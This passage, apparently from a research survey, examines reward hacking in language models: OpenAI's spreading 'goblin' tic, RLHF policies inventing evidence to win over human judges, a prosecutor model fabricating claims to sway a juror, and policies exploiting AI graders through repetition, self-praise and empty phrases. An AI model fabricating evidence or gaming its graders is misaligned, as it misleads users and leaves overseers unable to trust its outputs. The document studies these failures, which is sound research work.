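Even without that refinement, OpenAI's evidence is better than what outsiders had for earlier tics. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes Juzek and Ward's investigation into the overuse of words such as "delve". They found no evidence that the models' architecture, sampling method or raw training data was responsible. Their tests were consistent with a role for RLHF, but they couldn't determine the cause. Outsiders still can't check much of OpenAI's work on this because, as Lambert notes, little had been published about personality training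 by mid-2026.

### How the habit reached other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates over training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 10 to 100 mentions per thousand responses, the rate without it might rise from 0.1 to 1. The model uses the same weights under every prompt, so an update that makes a metaphor more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

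The figures from ChatGPT's users fit this less neatly. The 40-fold rise under Nerdy and the 1.6-fold rise under the default personality are far from proportional, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The user figures compare finished models, so other stages of training may have suppressed the habit in ordinary responses. The large rises under Quirky and Friendly suggest that the habit spread most to prompts resembling Nerdy's, though those personalities may also have had rewards with a similar bias.

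Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit that a model learns under one system prompt stays limited to that prompt. They fine-tuned copies of small open models to imitate responses that always mention a goblin, using a different system prompt for each copy. One prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of responses under that prompt and 50.5 percent under others.

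With persona prompts, by contrast, the rate averaged 63.8 percent under the training prompt and 0.4 percent elsewhere, across three such prompts. Zhao and colleagues found more generally that a habit spreads less when the training prompt moves the model's internal state further from its default.

But earlier training could remove this barrier. A first round of goblin training with no system prompt brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4 percent, and a second round under a persona prompt raised it to 68 percent. A reward for one personality might therefore affect the whole model much more if it already mentions goblins in its ordinary style.

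These experiments used imitation, with no reward, so they are only a rough guide to OpenAI's case. They also don't contradict OpenAI's finding of proportional growth, because the untrained models presumably almost never mentioned goblins, and even 0.4 percent could be a large relative increase.

Desirable traits can spread in the same way. In another experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including ones for deception and harmful advice, even when the added training covered only one domain.

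### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI proposes a five-step feedback loop to explain why the habit kept growing.

| Step | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. A reward favours playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to do this |
| 2. Some rewarded outputs contain a tic | The reward favoured creature words in 76.2 percent of datasets |
| 3. The tic becomes more common in new outputs | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
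| 4. Developers reuse the outputs as examples for fine-tuning | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" |
| 5. The model becomes more inclined to produce the tic | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did |

The evidence for the first three steps is direct. For step 4, OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found, or how many came from models trained on the Nerdy reward. Step 5 is an inference. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after its release, so the reused examples are a plausible reason why it mentioned goblins. However, OpenAI began training it before finding the cause, so the training may also have included the faulty reward. Training one copy without the reward and another without the reused examples would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports neither experiment.

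A model that copies its examples perfectly mentions goblins exactly as often as they do, so imitation alone wouldn't make the habit grow. For it to grow, the way developers choose examples must favour goblins, as it might if they select outputs with high rewards. Mixing personalities would also increase the habit. Suppose a fine-tuning set had the same mix of responses as ChatGPT's traffic, but without the system prompts. Its average goblin rate would be about 2.9 times the rate in non-Nerdy responses (97.5/33.3). A model that imitated it would then mention goblins almost three times as often in ordinary conversation, although only one example in 40 came from Nerdy.

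The loop can only start if the model already mentions goblins sometimes. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, points to slang on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins, and to reported deals in 2024 that let OpenAI train on text from both sites. The blogger began seeing the words regularly in ChatGPT in late March 2025, more than seven months before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started before that model. The two explanations are compatible, because the model could have picked up the words from slang and the reward could then have made them more frequent.

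### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used fewer creature words. This drop is weak evidence that the model's underlying tendency to use them had gone, because removing the prompt that produced two thirds of the goblin mentions would lower the count even if the model stayed the same.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Its search had found other tics, including mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

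These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted it the day before the explanation appeared. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. It suppresses the words but leaves the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove it.

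The instruction prompted amateurs to test the models. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post written before OpenAI's explanation, reports asking GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G. With no system prompt, it answered "giraffe" every time. It also never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The post treats these results as evidence against the idea that the habit came from RLHF.

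That conclusion was too strong, since zero goblins in ten responses is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. The questions also asked the model to name creatures or choose a topic, whereas the model's habit was to use creatures as metaphors in playful writing. One commenter saw goblins and tiny hats in every other turn after asking ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and telling it they liked the goblins.

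Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that could confine goblin mentions to one personality. They trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" while applying a KL penalty to its responses under the default prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty cut the average rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 percent and left the rate under the training prompt about the same. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment on code, a similar penalty cut cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent. Cheating almost disappeared under the training prompt too, so when a model is trained with rewards, the penalty may prevent a habit altogether instead of confining it to one prompt.

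Nobody has reported trying this on a reward for personality. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published goblin counts for models after GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't tell how well its own fixes worked.

### Reward hacking or a style that spread

Under the Nerdy prompt, the goblins fit the definition of reward hacking, though the case is mild. OpenAI meant to reward a playful personality, and the model earned more reward than intended by using creature words. The problem was how often goblins appeared, since a single mention was not necessarily a mistake and OpenAI calls an occasional one charming.

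Goblin mentions in other conversations are harder to classify, because the Nerdy reward didn't apply there. Some other reward might have favoured them, but OpenAI's audit singled out only the Nerdy one. Most likely, the habit began as reward hacking and then spread to conversations where it wasn't rewarded. This resembles means-ends misgeneralisation, because a goblin metaphor is one means of being playful and the model kept using it when nobody had asked for playfulness. "Goal misgeneralisation" seems too strong, since a verbal tic doesn't require the model to pursue any goal.

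The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* relates the episode to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts every available resource into them. It calls the goblins the cleanest evidence so far for the optimisation mechanics behind such arguments. The Nerdy reward did make an unintended way of scoring well more common, which is one part of Bostrom's argument, but Meta's controlled experiment with hearts is cleaner evidence of that. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that a model planned to mention goblins or acted to protect the habit, as the more alarming parts of the argument would require.

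## Do models trained on human feedback learn to mislead?

If people reward answers that look right, a model may get more reward by making wrong answers look right, even though nobody asked it to persuade anyone. A convincing argument for a wrong answer is hard to catch because it influences the same judgement that readers use to check it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges to test whether models trained on human feedback learn to mislead, and reported that they do under ordinary training. A later re-examination found that, during training, the model was not given most of the facts and its grader was given none of them. Together, the two results help identify when training rewards persuasion.

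### Arguing for an answer

The main task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one of the two answers and write an argument for it. The policy started as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate example answers and arguments.

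Wen and colleagues trained two policies, each against a different reward model. They trained the general reward model on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two models and choose the better reply. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about QuALITY questions. They kept the answer key out of training and used it as the gold score.

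The researchers then hired 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each judge saw the question, the passage, and one policy's answer and argument, without knowing which policy had written them. The judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, so the judges could check only parts of it.

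| | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The last row covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy hardly changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

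These figures also show that, with the general reward model, practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. An approved wrong answer counts towards both the approval rate and the error rate, while a right answer counts towards exactly one of them. The two rates therefore add up to the accuracy plus twice the share of answers that were wrong but approved. That share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points.

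The judges used their full three minutes for both policies, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The error rate rose for 76 percent of judges with the general reward model and 71 percent with the task-specific one, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible judges. In a separate programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points with little change in correctness, and the judges' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

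### What made the arguments convincing

The policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones looked like real evidence. On one question, about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy defended the wrong answer with quotations full of dates, researchers' names and dollar amounts, which Wen and colleagues say it made up. A judge agreed with the policy and cited the statistics as a reason.

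Some arguments quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so checking the quotation didn't reveal the error. Others contained errors about cause and effect that were subtle enough for judges to miss. The trained policy also contradicted itself less. Before training, one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which made the flaw obvious.

The policy made its answers look better supported without getting more of them right, which is a clear case of improving the rewarded means without achieving the intended end. People want consistency and evidence in an argument, and rewarding these should favour correct answers because they normally have better support than wrong ones.

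Wen and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the answer key. Its accuracy rose, and judges accepted its wrong answers far less often than those of the policies trained on reward models. Many of its arguments were unconvincing and left the judges unsure.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 conference paper, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment. They had planned to build on the published code and began by repeating the run with the general reward model. As in the original run, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies also chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A for some policies and B for others.

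The cause appeared to be that the training code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o labeled 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples as insufficient.

That left the policy very little to gain by answering correctly. If it answers 12 percent of questions correctly from the text and guesses on the other 88 percent, half of the guesses should be right, so its expected accuracy is 12 + 44, or 56 percent. It started at about 52 percent. Clues in the wording of questions could raise this ceiling, but only slightly unless they were common.

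The reward model had even less information. Its input contained the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably have assumed the list was abbreviated.

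Always choosing B resembles the maths model's habit of always choosing A, but here no letter was more likely to be correct. When a policy can't find the answer, always guessing B is as accurate as any other guess, and the policy can still improve its argument. The published model already chose B 88.5 percent of the time before any reinforcement learning, so some of the habit came from earlier training.

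Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They switched to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which can take much longer inputs, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They required the policy to reason before choosing an answer. The reward model's new instructions distinguished quotations that matched the passage word for word from those that didn't. As the reward rose, accuracy also rose, from 49 to 72 percent, though a training curve in the appendix shows a rise from 36 to 70 percent.

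### How much of the finding survives

Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long document, and that earlier research on supervising AI had also withheld the text from its judges. The team added that nobody had prompted the policy to deceive or trained it on deceptive examples, and that truncated inputs are common outside the richest laboratories.

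The reply's point about the grader is reasonable. The human judges had the passage but no time to read it, and much real feedback comes from people in a similar position. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier research gave its judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. Without such help, a grader can't penalise an invented quotation.

The reply is much less convincing about the policy. A developer who wants answers about a document will normally supply the document, and a reader of the original paper would assume that Wen and colleagues had done so. The paper presented the behaviour as the product of "standard, innocuous practices", whereas the reply calls the experiment a model organism, meaning a failure that researchers produce on purpose to study it. The second description is fairer, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper made.

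The rerun also changed the model, the prompts and the amount of text all at once, so it can't show which change mattered. To test this, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the policy truncated passages and withholding the passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which is how they define reward hacking. Missing text alone therefore can't explain the original decline. The newer model may behave differently, or the new prompts may have helped. For instance, if the reward model could still tell which quotations were genuine, inventing them would no longer have increased the reward.

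Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the original claim by Wen and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with approval that rises much faster than accuracy. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to sound right, and only human judges could show whether it misled them. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, which had caused the largest rise in judges' errors, though they expect the same faults to have affected it.

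The judges were misled, regardless of any fault in the training code. But the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF would have this effect, because a normal training run gives the policy a better way to earn its reward. *The Policy Cliff* attributes the result to human biases that the reward model had absorbed. A reward model without human biases would have had the same trouble, because it hadn't been given the passage.

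### When persuasion pays

A simple calculation makes the condition more precise. Suppose a grader gives an average of k more points to a correct answer than to an equally well-argued wrong one, and the policy can raise its accuracy by Δa. Becoming more accurate then earns it

k · Δa

A model can't raise its score by giving more correct answers if the grader can't recognise them or the model can't find them. Better-sounding arguments can raise the score in either case. In the original experiment, the grader could barely recognise correct answers and the model could barely find them. In the repaired one, accuracy rose by 23 points and the grader could check the answers, so the model could raise its score by answering honestly.

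Chandna and colleagues fixed the problem for the policy and the grader at the same time, so their rerun can't show which fix mattered more. The grader's fix may have mattered more, because judges accepted wrong answers much less often from the policy whose grader had the answer key, even though that policy presumably worked from the same shortened passages. In practice, it is probably more common for the policy to have facts that the grader lacks, as when a seller knows a product better than the customer does.

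### Training on simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025) created that arrangement in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different personas, who compared two messages and chose one without seeing the source.

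The models then learned to imitate the winning messages. This is selection followed by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but like reinforcement learning, it makes the traits of winning messages more common. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

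| Flagged behaviour | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Figures not in the source, campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts, social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Figures not in the source, social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

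Nine of the ten rates rose. One pitch called a watch case silicone, though the description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. A 40 percent rise in Qwen3's misrepresentation means that about four more pitches in a test set of 1,024 contained misrepresentation. The abstract also pairs one model's 4.9-point gain in votes with the other model's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. The only very large change is in Qwen3's social media posts, and on the same task Llama 3.1 invented fewer figures after training.

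The misleading content may not have won the extra approval. Qwen3's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.5 percent of the time, so the additional misrepresentation can't have helped much. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by life story, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Invented figures in campaign statements did not become more common, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

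Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 choices, close to the result with simulated customers. El and Zou's statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats every choice as independent, although the choices covered only 49 pairs of descriptions. People may also have preferred the trained model's descriptions because they were better written. El and Zou point out that real customers know things a simulated audience doesn't and can punish a false claim.

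*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar combination after RLHF. The share of responses that got the evaluator's top rating rose sharply, to more than 80 percent, while all four measured kinds of misleading language became more common on a test about products. One of them was paltering, which means misleading somebody with true statements, so checking each fact separately wouldn't catch it.

### A prosecutor whose juror can't see the evidence

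Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, provide stronger evidence, because they used reinforcement learning and gave each case a fixed list of facts. The cases came from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained played the prosecutor and could read the evidence, while a larger model played a juror who couldn't. After each of three arguments, the juror stated the probability that it would convict. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

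This is a borderline case of text-only training because the juror's replies make it a conversation, but the prosecutor could still act only by writing. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present."

Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model acting as prosecutor raised a juror's probability of conviction from 10 percent to about 59 percent on average. After 100 training steps, the model raised it from 10 percent to about 96 percent, and its fabricated claims had increased from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings that weren't part of training, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition.

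The same model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications. It was almost certain to convict as a juror, but when it checked claims against the evidence as an auditor, it found invented facts in nearly every trial. The difference came mostly from what it was given to read and asked to do in each role.

Across 8,800 trials, after adjusting for the strength of each case, the tactics most strongly associated with conviction included false information, distorted evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument, an honest tactic, was also associated with conviction. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so it did not steer the policy towards honest ones.

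Wei and colleagues tested whether the fabrications were lies by asking the prosecutor models whether claims that the auditor had marked as fabricated were true. Later versions of the policy were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. At least some of the false claims were therefore errors that the policy couldn't recognise. Training had rewarded the claims whether or not the policy could tell that they were false.

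Wei and colleagues tried to fix this by training the policy to recognise fabrications. Its detection became nearly perfect, but it used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Even when a policy can recognise the truth, training gives it no incentive to tell the truth if the grader rewards a falsehood equally.

Telling the policy which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded during training. In some cases, the policy listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument. Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic the auditor found, which cut the number of such tactics by more than half after 200 steps. With the penalty, persuasiveness also improved less. The shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter over training, compared with three quarters without the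 penalty. Adding honest examples from a stronger model before training improved both results.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted evidence. The same auditor both imposed the penalty and measured the improvement, so the policy may have partly learned to write falsehoods the auditor would miss.

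## Text written to please an AI grader

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't judge whether a short story is good or medical advice is sound. To train a model on such work, developers increasingly ask a second language model to grade it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56 percent of real use of language models is open-ended in this way. An AI grader needs only instructions, whereas a reward model has to learn from many human choices.

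The approach also relies on judging being easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues had a small model write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model tended to prefer the chosen stories to ones the small model had written in a single attempt. The small model could therefore recognise better stories than it usually wrote, so its judgements can provide a signal for training.

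### From criteria to a score

The simplest AI grader compares a response with a reference answer and replies yes or no. For open-ended work, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. The grader decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

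R = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

where every weight counts as a positive number. Suppose a rubric for a question about fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for stating the right dose of a medicine, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that does the first and third but leaves out the dose scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. An empty answer scores 0.2, because it doesn't recommend antibiotics.

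A grader can also compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. If the policy writes eight responses, the grader compares each one with the other seven, and a response's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins. The average reward is always one half, so the policy can't raise all its scores at once. But a response can still earn more reward through anything that makes the grader prefer it, including a trick.

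### Better marks for worse answers

Rubric grading can go wrong when the grader credits a criterion the response doesn't meet, or when the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the grades.

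Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly started to credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weaker grader but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. Both graders made mundane errors, accepting half of a two-part requirement, treating an implied claim as stated, or crediting an answer for the right topic when it lacked the specific point. The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors, but the mix of error types was similar.

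Using a stronger grader did not correct the flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

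The rubrics' weights help explain this. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of the first group that answers satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 percent and lowered the share of the second from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. After weighting, the first change adds about 13 points out of 100 to the score and the second removes less than 0.2, so becoming less careful barely lowered the policy's score. The scoring formula allows criteria for undesirable features, but the rubrics in these datasets had none.

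The checkers are also language models, and without a rubric they may score shorter answers higher. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether adding penalties to the rubric would help, so their account of the cause is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Stray tokens in stories

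Motwani and colleagues found stranger shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction. In the run that went wrong, an AI grader scored each story against a fixed rubric, and that score was the reward. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained model levelled off at around 55 to 65 percent within a few hundred steps.

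The stories became more repetitive, with a score for repeated phrases rising 18 percent, from 11.51 for the untrained model to 13.58. Some stories also contained stray tokens that weren't English. In one, a sentence about a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for" has such tokens apparently where a length of time belongs, and then continues normally. Motwani and colleagues don't give the share of stories affected.

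They call both habits reward hacking, but the evidence is better for the repetition, which they measured. They don't show that stray tokens raised a story's score. The grader may just have failed to penalise the tokens, which would make them damage from training that the reward did not prevent. Grading a sample of stories with and without the tokens would settle whether they raised the score.

To fix the problem, the researchers had a frozen copy of the starting model compare stories in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. They also introduced the criteria gradually, adding one every 100 steps and giving the newest criterion half of the total weight. They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, stories got worse overall after about 100 steps even though they kept improving on that criterion.

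With both changes, the repetition score fell to 7.52, well below the untrained model's. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred each version's stories to the untrained model's.

| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparison of pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the gain came from the comparisons. When a grader gives nearly every story top marks, its scores provide little information about which is better, whereas a comparison always produces a winner. On health questions, where the criteria are easier to check, most of the gain came from adding the criteria in stages. Three professional annotators also preferred the repaired policy's stories to the untrained model's 70.5 percent of the time, so human readers saw an improvement as well as AI judges.

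When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty to the repaired method, its win rate fell from 73.9 to 50.5 percent, practically no improvement over the untrained model. A weaker penalty might have done better, but the result shows why developers are tempted to train without one.

### Critics that multiplied their criticisms

Some language models are trained as graders. The grader reads two answers to a question, writes a critique and picks the better answer. Because there are only two choices, it can often pick correctly for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that even strong models wrote flawed critiques for roughly 20 to 30 percent of their correct picks. They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human-written critiques of the same answers. Another language model extracted the points in each critique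 and measured the overlap.

The first measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. The critic learned to make too many criticisms, since each one might match a human point and wrong ones were not penalized. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

The researchers switched to a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match the human's:

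F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a person makes two points, and the critic makes two, one of which matches. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the critic instead lists 20 points and covers both of the person's, recall rises to 1 but precision falls to 0.1, so F1 drops to 0.18 and listing everything no longer raises the score.

After longer training, the critic also learned to raise its score by repeating the same criticism. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't explain why this worked, but the model measuring the overlap probably counted each copy as a new match. In the example, nine copies of the matching point and one wrong point would give a precision of 0.9 and, with recall still at 0.5, an F1 of 0.64. The critic earned the similarity reward whenever F1 exceeded 0.5, so repetition would earn it a reward it would otherwise have missed.

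The reward formula counted similarity only when the critic had picked the right answer. That condition did not prevent the repetition, and the critic's reward for correct picks fell as its responses grew longer. The researchers then told the model measuring similarity to check for repeated arguments first. They describe this briefly in an appendix and give no figures for either shortcut or for the effect of the last fix.

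Recall had looked like a good measure before training. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified sound critiques at least as accurately as F1 in every comparison, and its best result, 94 percent, was the highest of any method they tried. Those critiques came from models that had not been trained to raise recall, so training had not rewarded them for listing every possible fault. Meta's test of its predicted hearts had the same weakness.

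### Explanations that shrank to a label

A reward that doesn't depend on a model's explanation can also change that explanation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's rules. The model was supposed to reason through the relevant policy step by step and then give a true-or-false verdict. At first, the main reward was for matching an expert's verdict, which a simple program could check.

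During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became little more than a label. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, because the model had stopped producing the reasoning they wanted but still received reward for the verdict.

The rate of factual errors in the explanations also appeared to improve, but mainly because the explanations were shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer watching only the error rate would have thought the model was becoming more reliable.

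An accuracy reward doesn't favour short explanations over long ones unless length affects the verdict, so the reward alone may not explain the decline. The training algorithm may have contributed, since Liu and colleagues changed how it handled responses of different lengths to reduce a bias. They also trained without a KL penalty.

In this case the AI grader was part of the fix. The new reward gave equal weight to the verdict, the format, a target length and the quality of the reasoning, which a language model or a person graded using a rubric. The table shows F1 for one moderation task. F1 combines recall, the share of violations the model caught, and precision, the share of its accusations that were right.

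| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Verdict, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Verdict, format, length and reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding length alone did not improve Qwen3's F1, while grading the reasoning raised it by 0.12. The margins of error are wide, about ±0.1, but both models improved with the full reward.

The repaired reward can also be exploited. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong verdict with a well-formatted explanation of the right length that impresses the grader earns 0.75, and the right verdict adds only 0.25. Liu and colleagues had already seen models first trained on worked examples write plausible justifications that the policy didn't support. A grader that misses such errors would reward them, so the grade for reasoning needs checking against something else as training continues.

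### Which flaw a policy finds

A grader may have many faults that no policy ever exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting faults. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature. The features were certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus in ways that lowered the ordinary score.

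The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In training on instructions, it learned to exploit the bonus for favoured words in 116 steps, for the format in 301 and for self-praise in 478. At the start, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, so training for quality would have made them more common anyway. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, so training for quality would have discouraged it.

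Self-praise did the most harm once the model found it. On a benchmark of health conversations, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. The planted bonus was large and all-or-nothing, so a model might exploit a subtler natural bias more slowly. But the bonus was the only difference between the trained models, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that it caused the lower score.

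A grader's natural faults can be just as damaging. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that collapsed into writing empty opening phrases because its grader accepted them as correct answers. They nearly eliminated the fault by retraining the grader on similar phrases marked as wrong.

A policy must write a pattern before it can be rewarded for it, so predicting what the policy will do takes more than knowing what the grader wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each pattern by how often the grader accepted it. Suppose the policy writes one empty phrase once in 1,000 responses, and the grader accepts it 90 percent of the time. Suppose it writes another once in 100 responses, and the grader accepts that one 30 percent of the time. The second phrase earns reward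 more than three times as often, so it should take over first.

This product identified the first fault to be exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the grader's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. The researchers had to add the patterns to the policy's training examples beforehand because the original model wrote them too rarely for any to become common during training.

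Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a trick that the grader accepts scores no higher than the other responses when the policy can solve the problem honestly. If all the honest attempts fail, the trick scores higher than the rest, and training strongly reinforces it.

### Essays revised for the same judge

Scores can drift away from quality even when nobody trains the model. In an early example, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same language model to judge and revise essays. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric, suggested changes, and then revised the essay. Twenty-three hired annotators with backgrounds in the humanities scored the essays using the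 same rubric.

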